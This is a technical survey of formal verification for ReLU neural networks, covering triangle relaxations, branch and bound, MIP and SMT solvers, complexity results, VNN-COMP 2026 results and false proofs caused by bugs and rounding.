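*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) gives an example in which the triangle relaxation produces a loose bound. The larger of two numbers x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, their maximum is at most 1. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (x − y + 1)/2, and the bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this bound equals 1.5, because the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 when its true output is 0. The bound can't be improved by tightening the intervals,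 which are already exact, or by adjusting the upper line, whose slope is fixed. The paper also proves that no other way of building the maximum from finitely many ReLUs makes this relaxation exact.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on trained networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They solved the triangle relaxation to its optimum, including the bounds of every hidden neuron, in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

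| Method | What it establishes about the share of test images on which the network can fail |
|---|---|
| PGD | At least 15.86% |
| Exact solver, up to one hour per problem | At least 16.25% and at most 34.37% |
| Best possible triangle relaxation | At most 61.59% |
| Fast relaxation with preset slopes | At most 71.34% |

For at least 27% of test images, the exact solver proved robustness and the best triangle relaxation did not. Perfect optimisation closed less than a third of the gap between the fast relaxation and the exact solver's upper limit. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same shape trained on relaxed bounds, where the best triangle relaxation gave 17.24% at the same ε and the true figure was 14.45%.

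This barrier applies to methods that describe a ReLU only by its summed input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by using the separate inputs that make up z. In the maximum example, the verifier can add the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds whenever both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact limit of 1. Methods that constrain several neurons together are also tighter, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they remain incomplete, however much computation they use, unless the verifier transforms the network or divides the region into pieces.

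### Branch and bound

Dividing the problem into cases works because an undecided ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. For the maximum, the ReLU returns x − y when x ≥ y, so the output is x, and it returns zero when x < y, so the output is y. Neither x nor y can exceed 1, so the two cases together prove that the output cannot exceed 1, which the relaxation could not prove.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether the worst point of the relaxation is a real counterexample. If it is not, the verifier splits the problem in two and treats each part the same way. The property holds if every part has a positive bound.

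Splitting also rescues IBP on the example network with w = 0.8. After a split at x = 0.5, the bound on the left part is 0.1. On the right part, the direct link gives at least 0.4 and the hidden neuron subtracts at most 0.4, so the bound is exactly 0, which is not quite enough. A further split at 0.75 finishes the proof:

| Part of the region | Direct link, at least | Hidden neuron subtracts, at most | IBP bound |
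|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

With w = 1.2, the same three parts have bounds of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.15, so the trouble must lie between 0.75 and 1. The results for the two weights can now stand side by side:

| Method | w = 1.2 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin found by PGD from x = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | −0.1 | 0.1 |
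| Linear relaxation | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| IBP with three parts | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| IBP without splitting | −0.5 | −0.3 |

PGD started from x = 0 gives the same result for the broken and repaired networks. IBP without splitting fails to prove the property for either network, but the relaxation gives different results for the two.

A verifier can split the input region, as here, or split on the sign of a ReLU's input. Splitting the input region works well for networks with few inputs, such as many controllers. It is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 numbers once would create 2^3072 parts. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on ReLUs, choosing the next one by estimating how much fixing the sign of its input would improve the bound.

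The whole procedure is sound if the bound on each part is sound, but Xu and colleagues showed that it can still be incomplete, because splitting can create cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a network has the hidden neurons ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 0.2). One of the four cases, with the first neuron on and the second off, is empty because x would have to be at least 0.5 and below 0.2. A CROWN-type bound that only replaces the neurons by their lines does not account for this conflict, so it may return a negative number for the empty case that no further split can resolve. Xu and colleagues therefore pass unresolved cases to an LP solver, which detects the conflict, and prove that this restores completeness.

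They use the LP solver rarely because it is slow. On their easiest set of CIFAR-10 problems, an earlier verifier that used an LP solver for every bound needed 585 subproblems and 522.5 seconds on average. Their verifier needed 2,589 subproblems but only 11.86 seconds, because it computed bounds faster and processed hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Most leading verifiers now combine fast relaxations with branch and bound, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

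The order of the search matters when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first split produces parts with bounds of −2 and −1.8. A verifier that works through subproblems in the order it created them expands both parts before it reaches a real counterexample. The paper's program, Oliva, starts with the part whose bound is −2, finds a counterexample there, and saves two bound calculations. On 690 test problems, Oliva ran up to 25 times faster than existing tools for MNIST networks and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10 networks. It helped most when the property was false. It has far less to gain when the property is true, since the verifier then has to bound every part in any order.

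### Exact solvers

Before researchers had fast relaxations, they gave the complete problem to general-purpose solvers. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether any numbers satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. For verification, the formula requires that x lies in C, that every neuron computes its value correctly, and that the margin is zero or negative. Any solution is a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that no solution exists.

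Reluplex, from 2017, built such a solver around the simplex method for linear programming. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows them to violate the ReLU equation. It then fixes the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only when repeated fixes fail. Zhang, Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation for one input of a network with 300 neurons. A newer verifier, NeuralSAT, adds a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU signs leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict and avoids that combination for the rest of the search. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe NeuralSAT in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

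Mixed-integer programming (MIP) gives each undecided ReLU a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If a is the ReLU's output, four linear constraints define it exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces a to be 0, and setting d = 1 forces a to equal z. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the earlier triangle. A MIP solver starts from that relaxation and branches on the switches, so it also performs branch and bound, but it computes bounds with general-purpose linear programming instead of CROWN's quick substitutions.

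Exact solvers can find failures that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that PGD, with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1, could not make a small network misclassify. An exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two. MIP also remains useful inside faster tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 contest uses it for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

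### What exactness costs

N undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^N combinations of signs. Good bounds and splits avoid most of them in practice, but not in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the sign of every ReLU at a counterexample, linear programming can quickly confirm that one exists. The complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is co-NP-complete.

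The hardness proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns any such formula into a network as follows.

1. Each variable becomes an input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
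2. The first hidden layer tests each variable and its negation. For "a" it computes 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 1 at z = 1 and 0 at z = 0. A mirrored expression gives 1 for "not-a" when z = 0.
3. The second hidden layer adds the three values s in each clause and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). This is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is.
4. The output adds up the clauses, which gives the number that are satisfied.

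Allowing fractional inputs does not raise the maximum output, because the output at any input is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1. For a formula with k clauses, let the margin be k − ½ minus the output. If some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause, the margin there is −½. Otherwise the output never exceeds k − 1, so the margin is always at least ½. A verifier that could always decide in polynomial time whether the margin can be negative would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and with it every problem in NP.

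The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the stronger assumption that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by an AI model. OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. These refutations remove the lower bounds for verification that relied on the hypothesis. For example, Wurm's network has only 4n + 2k + 1 neurons besides its inputs. While the hypothesis stood, one could use a compact construction like this to argue that exact verification must take time exponential in the number of neurons, since a faster verifier would have solved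 3-SAT more quickly than the hypothesis allowed.

Verification remains NP-complete because that result did not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open. The refutation also does not supply a faster verifier. Wurm's construction turns formulas into networks, but using the new algorithm for verification would require the reverse, and standard ways of doing that can enlarge the problem enough to cancel the gain. Results that rest on other assumptions still hold. Wurm cites Soltanalian's result that adding random noise to the weights does not make exact verification easy. A sound and complete verifier with polynomial expected running time for such networks would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

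Verifying monotonicity is co-NP-complete, like verifying robustness. Verification can be harder still when the weights may vary, for example because a fault flips bits in memory. Wurm proves that deciding whether some permitted choice of weights leads to an unsafe output is at least as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, even for networks without any nonlinear step. The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values.

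### Cutting away what is already proved

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of cases by using information that earlier verifiers discarded. When a linear bound fails, it usually fails on only part of the region, so the method removes the part where the bound succeeded before continuing.

For the network g, for example, setting α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.3x, which is negative at x = 1 but positive for every x below ⅔. Only the inputs from ⅔ to 1 remain to be checked, and the hidden neuron is always on for these. The margin there is 0.7x − 0.3, which is at least ⅙, so the proof is complete without optimising the slope or splitting anything.

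On the original network with w = 1.2, repeated clipping isolates the inputs where the property fails. The bound −0.1x proves the property for negative x. Recomputing the lines on the interval from 0 to 1 gives the bound 0.3 − 0.4x, which proves it up to 0.75. Above 0.75 the neuron is always on, so the margin is 0.9 − x, which is positive up to 0.9. The remaining interval, from 0.9 to 1, is exactly the set of counterexamples.

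With more than one input, cutting a box along a sloping line leaves a shape that may no longer be a box. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. Relaxed clipping replaces the shape by the smallest box around it, using a simple formula for each side. Complete clipping keeps the cut. Suppose that a neuron's linear lower bound is a·x + c and that the remaining inputs satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(g·x + h) can only lower the first expression, so its minimum over the old box is still a valid bound:

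D(β) = (a + βg)·x₀ − Σ|a_j + βg_j|ε_j + c + βh.

Here x₀ is the centre of the box and ε_j is its radius along input j. The program finds the best β, a single number, by sorting the points where a term in the sum changes sign. With several cuts, it adjusts one β at a time.

If two inputs x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the minimum of −x − y is −2. A cut that leaves only x + y ≤ 1 raises the true minimum to −1. Relaxed clipping still gives −2, because each input can reach 1 on its own and so the box cannot shrink. Complete clipping with β = 1 gives the exact answer, −1. In the paper's comparison, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial LP solver of similar accuracy took 2.47 seconds.

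They added both methods to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 contest, and counted subproblems on three problem sets whose networks have few inputs.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
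| Networks in database systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems for the neural controllers but saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took longer. For the database networks, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. The number of subproblems alone is therefore a poor measure of a verifier's speed. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three sets.

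Clipping helps more on problems that were previously too hard to verify. For a neural controller that stabilises a simulated quadrotor, the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after solving 1.1 billion subproblems. For a version of the problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days.

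Gains on large image networks are smaller. On a set of CIFAR-100 problems, the strongest earlier configuration that Zhou and colleagues tested proved 121 properties, and adding clipping raised this to 131. Up to 168 of the properties may be true, so 37 remain undecided.

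## Search and proof measured on the same problems

Separate papers rarely show how much proof adds to a good attack, because each uses its own networks, time limits and computers. The yearly neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) runs every tool on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track, the main part of the contest, had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, called benchmarks.

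Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. The limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the large image network VGG-16. Teams chose between rented machines that cost the same, with or without a graphics processor (GPU).

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "proved" raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time (150/160). The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 problems the same weight as one of 1,080.

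The organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong, and the penalties reduced its score on two benchmarks to zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have come third instead of fourth. It came second in 2025, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues describe that contest, which was smaller and had 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026.

### Why tools attack first

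Most of the tools look for a counterexample before they try to prove anything. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives the usual order for control problems:

1. Run PGD. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Compute bounds on the whole region without splitting it. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Run branch and bound, starting from the bounds already computed.

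Another entrant, NNV, tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then tries a loose approximation of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis.

Trying an attack before a proof saves time because no amount of work can prove a false property. Suppose an attack takes time a, a proof attempt takes time b, and the attack settles a share q of the problems. Attacking first then takes a + (1 − q)b per problem on average, which is less than b whenever a < qb. In the 2026 regular track, one simple PGD attack settled 30% of the problems, so running it first saved time if it took less than 30% as long as a proof attempt. On some of the aircraft collision-avoidance problems (ACAS Xu), α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in under half a second, whereas proofs took around two seconds. The saving is much larger when a proof needs thousands of splits.

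### Three levels of effort

Three of the tools differ in how much they add to a search.

SobolBox uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It tests points spread evenly over the region, then searches the most promising areas with general-purpose optimisers. If no output in the range it has found would violate the property, it returns "proved". Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since a search can miss the worst input.

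SuperSimple runs PGD, then computes linear bounds without splitting, first with CROWN's preset slopes and then with optimised ones. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, wrote it as a baseline that a non-expert could run. α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound, extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and an exact solver for smaller networks.

On the example network with w = 1.2, SobolBox would find a failure within its first 32 points. Its even spacing puts one point in each of 32 equal parts of the region, and the last part lies entirely inside the failing interval from 0.9 to 1. Thirty-two random points would miss that interval 19% of the time. With w = 0.8, SobolBox could correctly answer "proved" without having a proof, while SuperSimple would produce one because the linear relaxation is exact on this network. For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the relaxation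 stays loose whatever slopes the tool chooses, so SuperSimple would answer "unknown" and α,β-CROWN would have to split.

Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 355 | None (204 unproved answers of "proved") |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Another tool that runs PGD, n2v, found 88% as many violations as the winner and 32% as many proofs. A search that takes little compute thus seems to find most of the violations that any tool finds, while most proofs need more than one pass of computing bounds.

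### Checking the totals against the benchmarks

These shares depend on which problems each tool attempted and how the proposers chose those problems. SuperSimple has results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, it found 1,007 violations, 93% of the winner's 1,087, and 544 proofs, 34% of the winner's 1,607.

More than half of the winner's violations come from one benchmark, SafeNLP. Its small networks recognise sensitive questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a human. Both tools found 662 violations there. Without SafeNLP, SuperSimple's share of the violations falls to 81%.

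| Benchmark | Violations: SuperSimple / winner | Proofs: SuperSimple / winner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| SafeNLP | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| NN4Sys (networks in computer systems) | 0 / 0 | 26 / 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| Certified-trained networks | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
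| SoundnessBench | 0 / 45 | 11 / 14 |

Most of the 80 violations that SuperSimple missed were in two benchmarks. SoundnessBench, whose designers deliberately hid counterexamples from PGD, had 45, and a set of logic formulas encoded as networks had 16. On the other 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple missed only 19 of 992 violations. These figures count only violations that the winner found, so they exclude any that every tool missed.

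Even SobolBox, which searches without gradients, did well on most of the benchmarks it entered. Outside SafeNLP, it found 152 of the winner's 165 violations, but on SafeNLP it found only 203 of 662. The 20-second limit may explain part of the shortfall, since SobolBox often took more than a minute on ACAS Xu.

The share of proofs is harder to interpret because some proposers removed easy cases. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that plain CROWN could prove, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Without these two benchmarks, its share of the winner's proofs rises from 34% to 41%. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, while the winner had one, so some of SuperSimple's missing proofs may be due to slow computation rather than a need for splitting.

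The extra effort added one proof for the malware classifiers and 168 for NN4Sys, so its benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. A developer could run a simple tool first to see how many problems remain before setting up a full verifier.

SobolBox's "proved" answers give a rough measure of how often a property holds when a search finds no counterexample. It gave 195 of them on four benchmarks where the leading tools settled every problem, so the organisers could have caught any mistake, and they marked none wrong. Nearly all of these problems had two to five inputs. On a fifth benchmark, about networks that generate road images from five inputs, the organisers credited nine "proved" answers and marked two wrong. The 300-point penalty exceeded the 190 points SobolBox had earned there, so it scored zero.

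### How far proof reaches

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, with 138 million weights and 150,528 input numbers. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network, some of which allow every pixel to change and others only a single pixel. In the smaller extended track, one network took about 1.2 million input numbers. All six of its properties were false, so tools had to find counterexamples but did not have to prove any property at that size.

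The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller includes a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The property to be proved covers a large part of the vehicle's possible states. Only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved any of the 68 cases where the property holds, and both proved all 68.

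The winner left 209 of the 3,373 problems unsolved:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Unsolved / total |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 77 / 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 40 / 200 |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 28 / 180 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 23 / 200 |
| Certified-trained networks | not listed | 22 / 60 |
| All others | various | 19 / 2,533 |

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. They are harder to bound than ReLU layers because they multiply together values that each depend on the input. The contest's versions are tiny, and the perturbation is only 1/255. Their designers had again removed the images that were easy to attack or easy to prove robust.

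One tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 of these properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, while the winner proved 127. A PGD attack with 1,000 restarts had already failed on every transformer image in the set, so a false answer of "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT's result needs an independent check before anyone treats these problems as solved.

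The benchmark of certified-trained networks contains six image classifiers trained on computed bounds, which should make them easier to verify. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties for up to 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), so some properties remain hard to verify even after this training. On a single machine, these timeouts alone would take about 35 days.

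For each network, Kaulen then chose two properties that α,β-CROWN had settled in under 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken it 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. In the contest, where the time limit averaged six minutes, the winner proved 27 of the 60 properties and found 11 violations. SuperSimple found all 11 violations but proved nothing, even though α,β-CROWN had settled 12 of the 60 problems within 10 seconds. The networks had been trained for provability, but a single pass of SuperSimple's bounds was still not enough to prove any of these properties.

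### A competitive verifier in two months

Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It found 1,161 violations and 1,947 proofs, 56 fewer answers in total than α,β-CROWN. The organisers list no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for the winner.

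α,β-CROWN rests on a series of research papers going back to 2018, and Vibecheck could use many of the same published methods. It combines linear bounds with optimised slopes, other ways of enclosing sets of outputs, an exact solver, and branch and bound on a GPU. Bak is also an organiser of the contest and had written an earlier verifier, nnenum. Vibecheck therefore shows what experts can build with an AI agent, and a newcomer might not do as well. Still, nnenum itself came eleventh in the same contest, with 58 answers marked wrong.

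Producing a fast verifier has evidently become much easier, but checking one has not become easier to the same extent. Vibecheck's list of incorrect results is empty because nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of its proofs, so this evidence for their correctness itself comes from a search.

### Running several verifiers

A tool with a lower total can solve problems that the winner cannot. On TinyImageNet, for example, Vibecheck found 39 violations and the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 38. The contest measures such differences imperfectly because teams tune their tools to benchmarks they know. Seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from the winner's team.

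König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, allowing each verifier up to an hour per problem. On 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, the best two verifiers that needed no GPU were Neurify, which solved 915, and VeriNet, which solved 841. When each got half an hour per problem, the two together solved 963, 5% more than Neurify alone in the same total time. On 2,500 MNIST problems, the gain was only 1%, from 1,799 to 1,817.

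Some differences between verifiers come from software compatibility rather than the strength of their methods. Among the GPU verifiers, BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 problems (2,332) but the fewest MNIST problems (1,188). König and colleagues attribute its failures on MNIST to unsupported network structures and other technical errors. Neurify and VeriNet each failed with errors on 1,400 of the CIFAR-10 problems. Verifiers might solve more of these problems with better support for file formats and layer types than with faster algorithms.

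Verifiers can also run in sequence, with the expensive one reserved for problems that the cheap one fails to prove. If the cheap verifier takes time T₁ per input and proves a share s, and the expensive one takes T₂, the average time is

T₁ + (1 − s)T₂.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each and ε = 0.1. One verifier used a linear relaxation. The other used semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains products of neuron values and gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation.

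| Training of the network | Proved by linear relaxation | Proved by SDP | Proved by the sequence | Time saved compared with SDP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the network's gradient | 42% | 88% | 88% | 42% |
| Bound from a linear relaxation | 82% | 88% | 88% | 82% |

The time saved equals the share that the linear relaxation proved, as the formula predicts when T₁ is negligible. A network whose training suits the linear relaxation therefore benefits most. Maleki and colleagues also ran the SDP verifier in stages, starting with fewer constraints, and dropped constraints that barely improved the bound. These changes raised the savings to 66% and 89.5% without losing any proofs.

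These savings are relative to a very slow baseline, since the SDP verifier alone took about five and a half hours per image. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 152 of the 180 CORA problems, whose networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, with an average time limit of 30 seconds. It already runs in stages, so adding another fast stage at the start would probably save far less than 89.5%.

A sequence of verifiers can prove more than any one of them alone, because one valid proof is enough. In another experiment on MNIST, Maleki and colleagues raised the share of proved images from 22% with an SDP verifier alone to 36% by running a less computationally demanding verifier first, because the SDP solver often failed to finish. But if a bug makes one verifier wrongly return "proved", the sequence accepts that result and never runs the verifiers that might have found the counterexample.

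## Wrong proofs: software bugs, rounding and deployment

The argument that a verifier is sound concerns an algorithm that calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, a developer runs a program that may have bugs, on a computer that rounds its results, and then installs the network on a different computer. An answer of "proved" can therefore be false in three ways:

- A bug makes the verifier compute something other than what its algorithm prescribes.
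- The program is correct, but rounding lifts a computed lower bound above the true minimum.
- The bound is correct for the network as written, but the deployed network computes a slightly different function.

A false "violated" result is easy to catch, but a false "proved" result can go unnoticed until somebody finds a real counterexample. People need verifiers most for problems where attacks fail to find one.

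### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a violation that would contradict them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark, but they have not been confirmed.

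To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks with counterexamples in known places. The networks sort inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes. For each network, the researchers generated ten random inputs and chose one point in the region around each to be the counterexample. Every input number at that point differs from the original by at least 98% of ε, so the point lies almost in a corner of the region. The training loss has two parts:

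loss = penalty unless the wrong class wins at the planted points + adversarial training loss over all regions.

The penalty falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted points easier for attacks to find. The two parts conflict, and training only on the newest PGD perturbations kept undoing the network's robustness to older ones. Each update therefore also uses perturbations from the previous 300 passes through the data.

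All 260 planted points became real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each), and kept the 206 cases in which every attack failed. In one network with ε = 0.5, changing each input number by 0.00026 was enough, on average, to move the planted point back to the correct class. Each network also has ten regions with no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every "proved" result is wrong.

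| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Hidden counterexamples it "proved" absent |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Convolutional, with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Convolutional, with the tanh function | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Vision transformers | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou (2024 version), PyRAT | None, but neither supports the transformers | 0 |

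The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split on neurons. When splitting the input region instead, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT gave four. No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected networks or the ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a tool that times out on every problem also gives no false proofs.

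α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small window of values by its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

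Agreement between verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct when they share code. SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all use auto_LiRPA, so if they give the same answer, they may only be repeating the same calculation.

### Problems with a known answer

SoundnessBench tests for false answers of "proved". Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems for which the correct answer is always "proved". One of their constructions starts with a layer that computes

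t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the whole region lies between a and b, the rest of the network receives the same values for every input. A single run then settles the property, however large the rest of the network is.

Another construction uses pairs of neurons that cannot both output zero, such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). Their inputs add up to 0.2, so the larger output is always at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately has to split cases to rule out both outputs being zero. With ten minutes per problem, PyRAT proved all 14 such problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

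Troxell and colleagues also computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for some networks and set ε to 99.9% of it. In the example network with w = 1.2, that distance from x = 0 is 0.9, so ε would be 0.8991 and the smallest margin 0.0009. The property holds, but several verifiers returned "violated" on problems like this. The main cause was numerical tolerance, since solvers commonly accept a point that misses a constraint by a tiny amount.

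A program that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score on the 225 problems, so they cannot expose a false proof. Troxell and colleagues therefore tried values of ε just above the exact distance, where the property fails. This revealed a bug in a popular verifier's handling of "or" conditions, which made it return "proved" for false properties. Robustness with more than two classes needs such a condition, because an input is a counterexample if any rival class wins. The developers have since fixed the bug. A mixed-integer solver computes the exact distances, so these labels depend on that solver being right. The other constructions rest on mathematical arguments that do not involve a verifier.

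The yearly contest also includes a benchmark with known answers. It consists of 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, each encoded as a network. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed scoring against known answers as an idea to explore.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A computer usually stores a real number as a floating-point number, which has a fixed count of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53 of them, so between 2^53 and 2^54 it can represent only even whole numbers. The order of additions can then change the result:

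2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

In the first sum, the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 back to 2^53 and the 1 disappears.

A rounding error can produce a false proof. Suppose that a margin equals 2^53 + 3 − 2^53 − 3.5, which is −0.5. The number 2^53 + 3 lies halfway between two double-precision numbers, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2^53 + 4. The computed margin is then 0.5, so the verifier returns "proved". A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In this example it would use 2^53 + 2, compute a margin of −1.5 and not return "proved". Networks rarely contain such large numbers, but smaller errors can have the same effect when the true margin is close to zero.

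Verifiers that use general-purpose optimisation solvers are more exposed to numerical errors, because they depend on the solver's tolerances and shortcuts. *No Soundness in the Real World* includes a test with a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to cause such errors in these solvers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation, gave wrong results on this network, but the verifiers that only propagate bounds did not.

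Careful rounding may also depend on the hardware. PyRAT's developers describe its floating-point calculations as sound on a CPU, but for the 2026 contest they chose a machine with a GPU, which that description may not cover.

### A deployed network is a different function

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would only prove properties of the network as a mathematical function. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must also model the rounding in the network's own computation, either exactly or conservatively.

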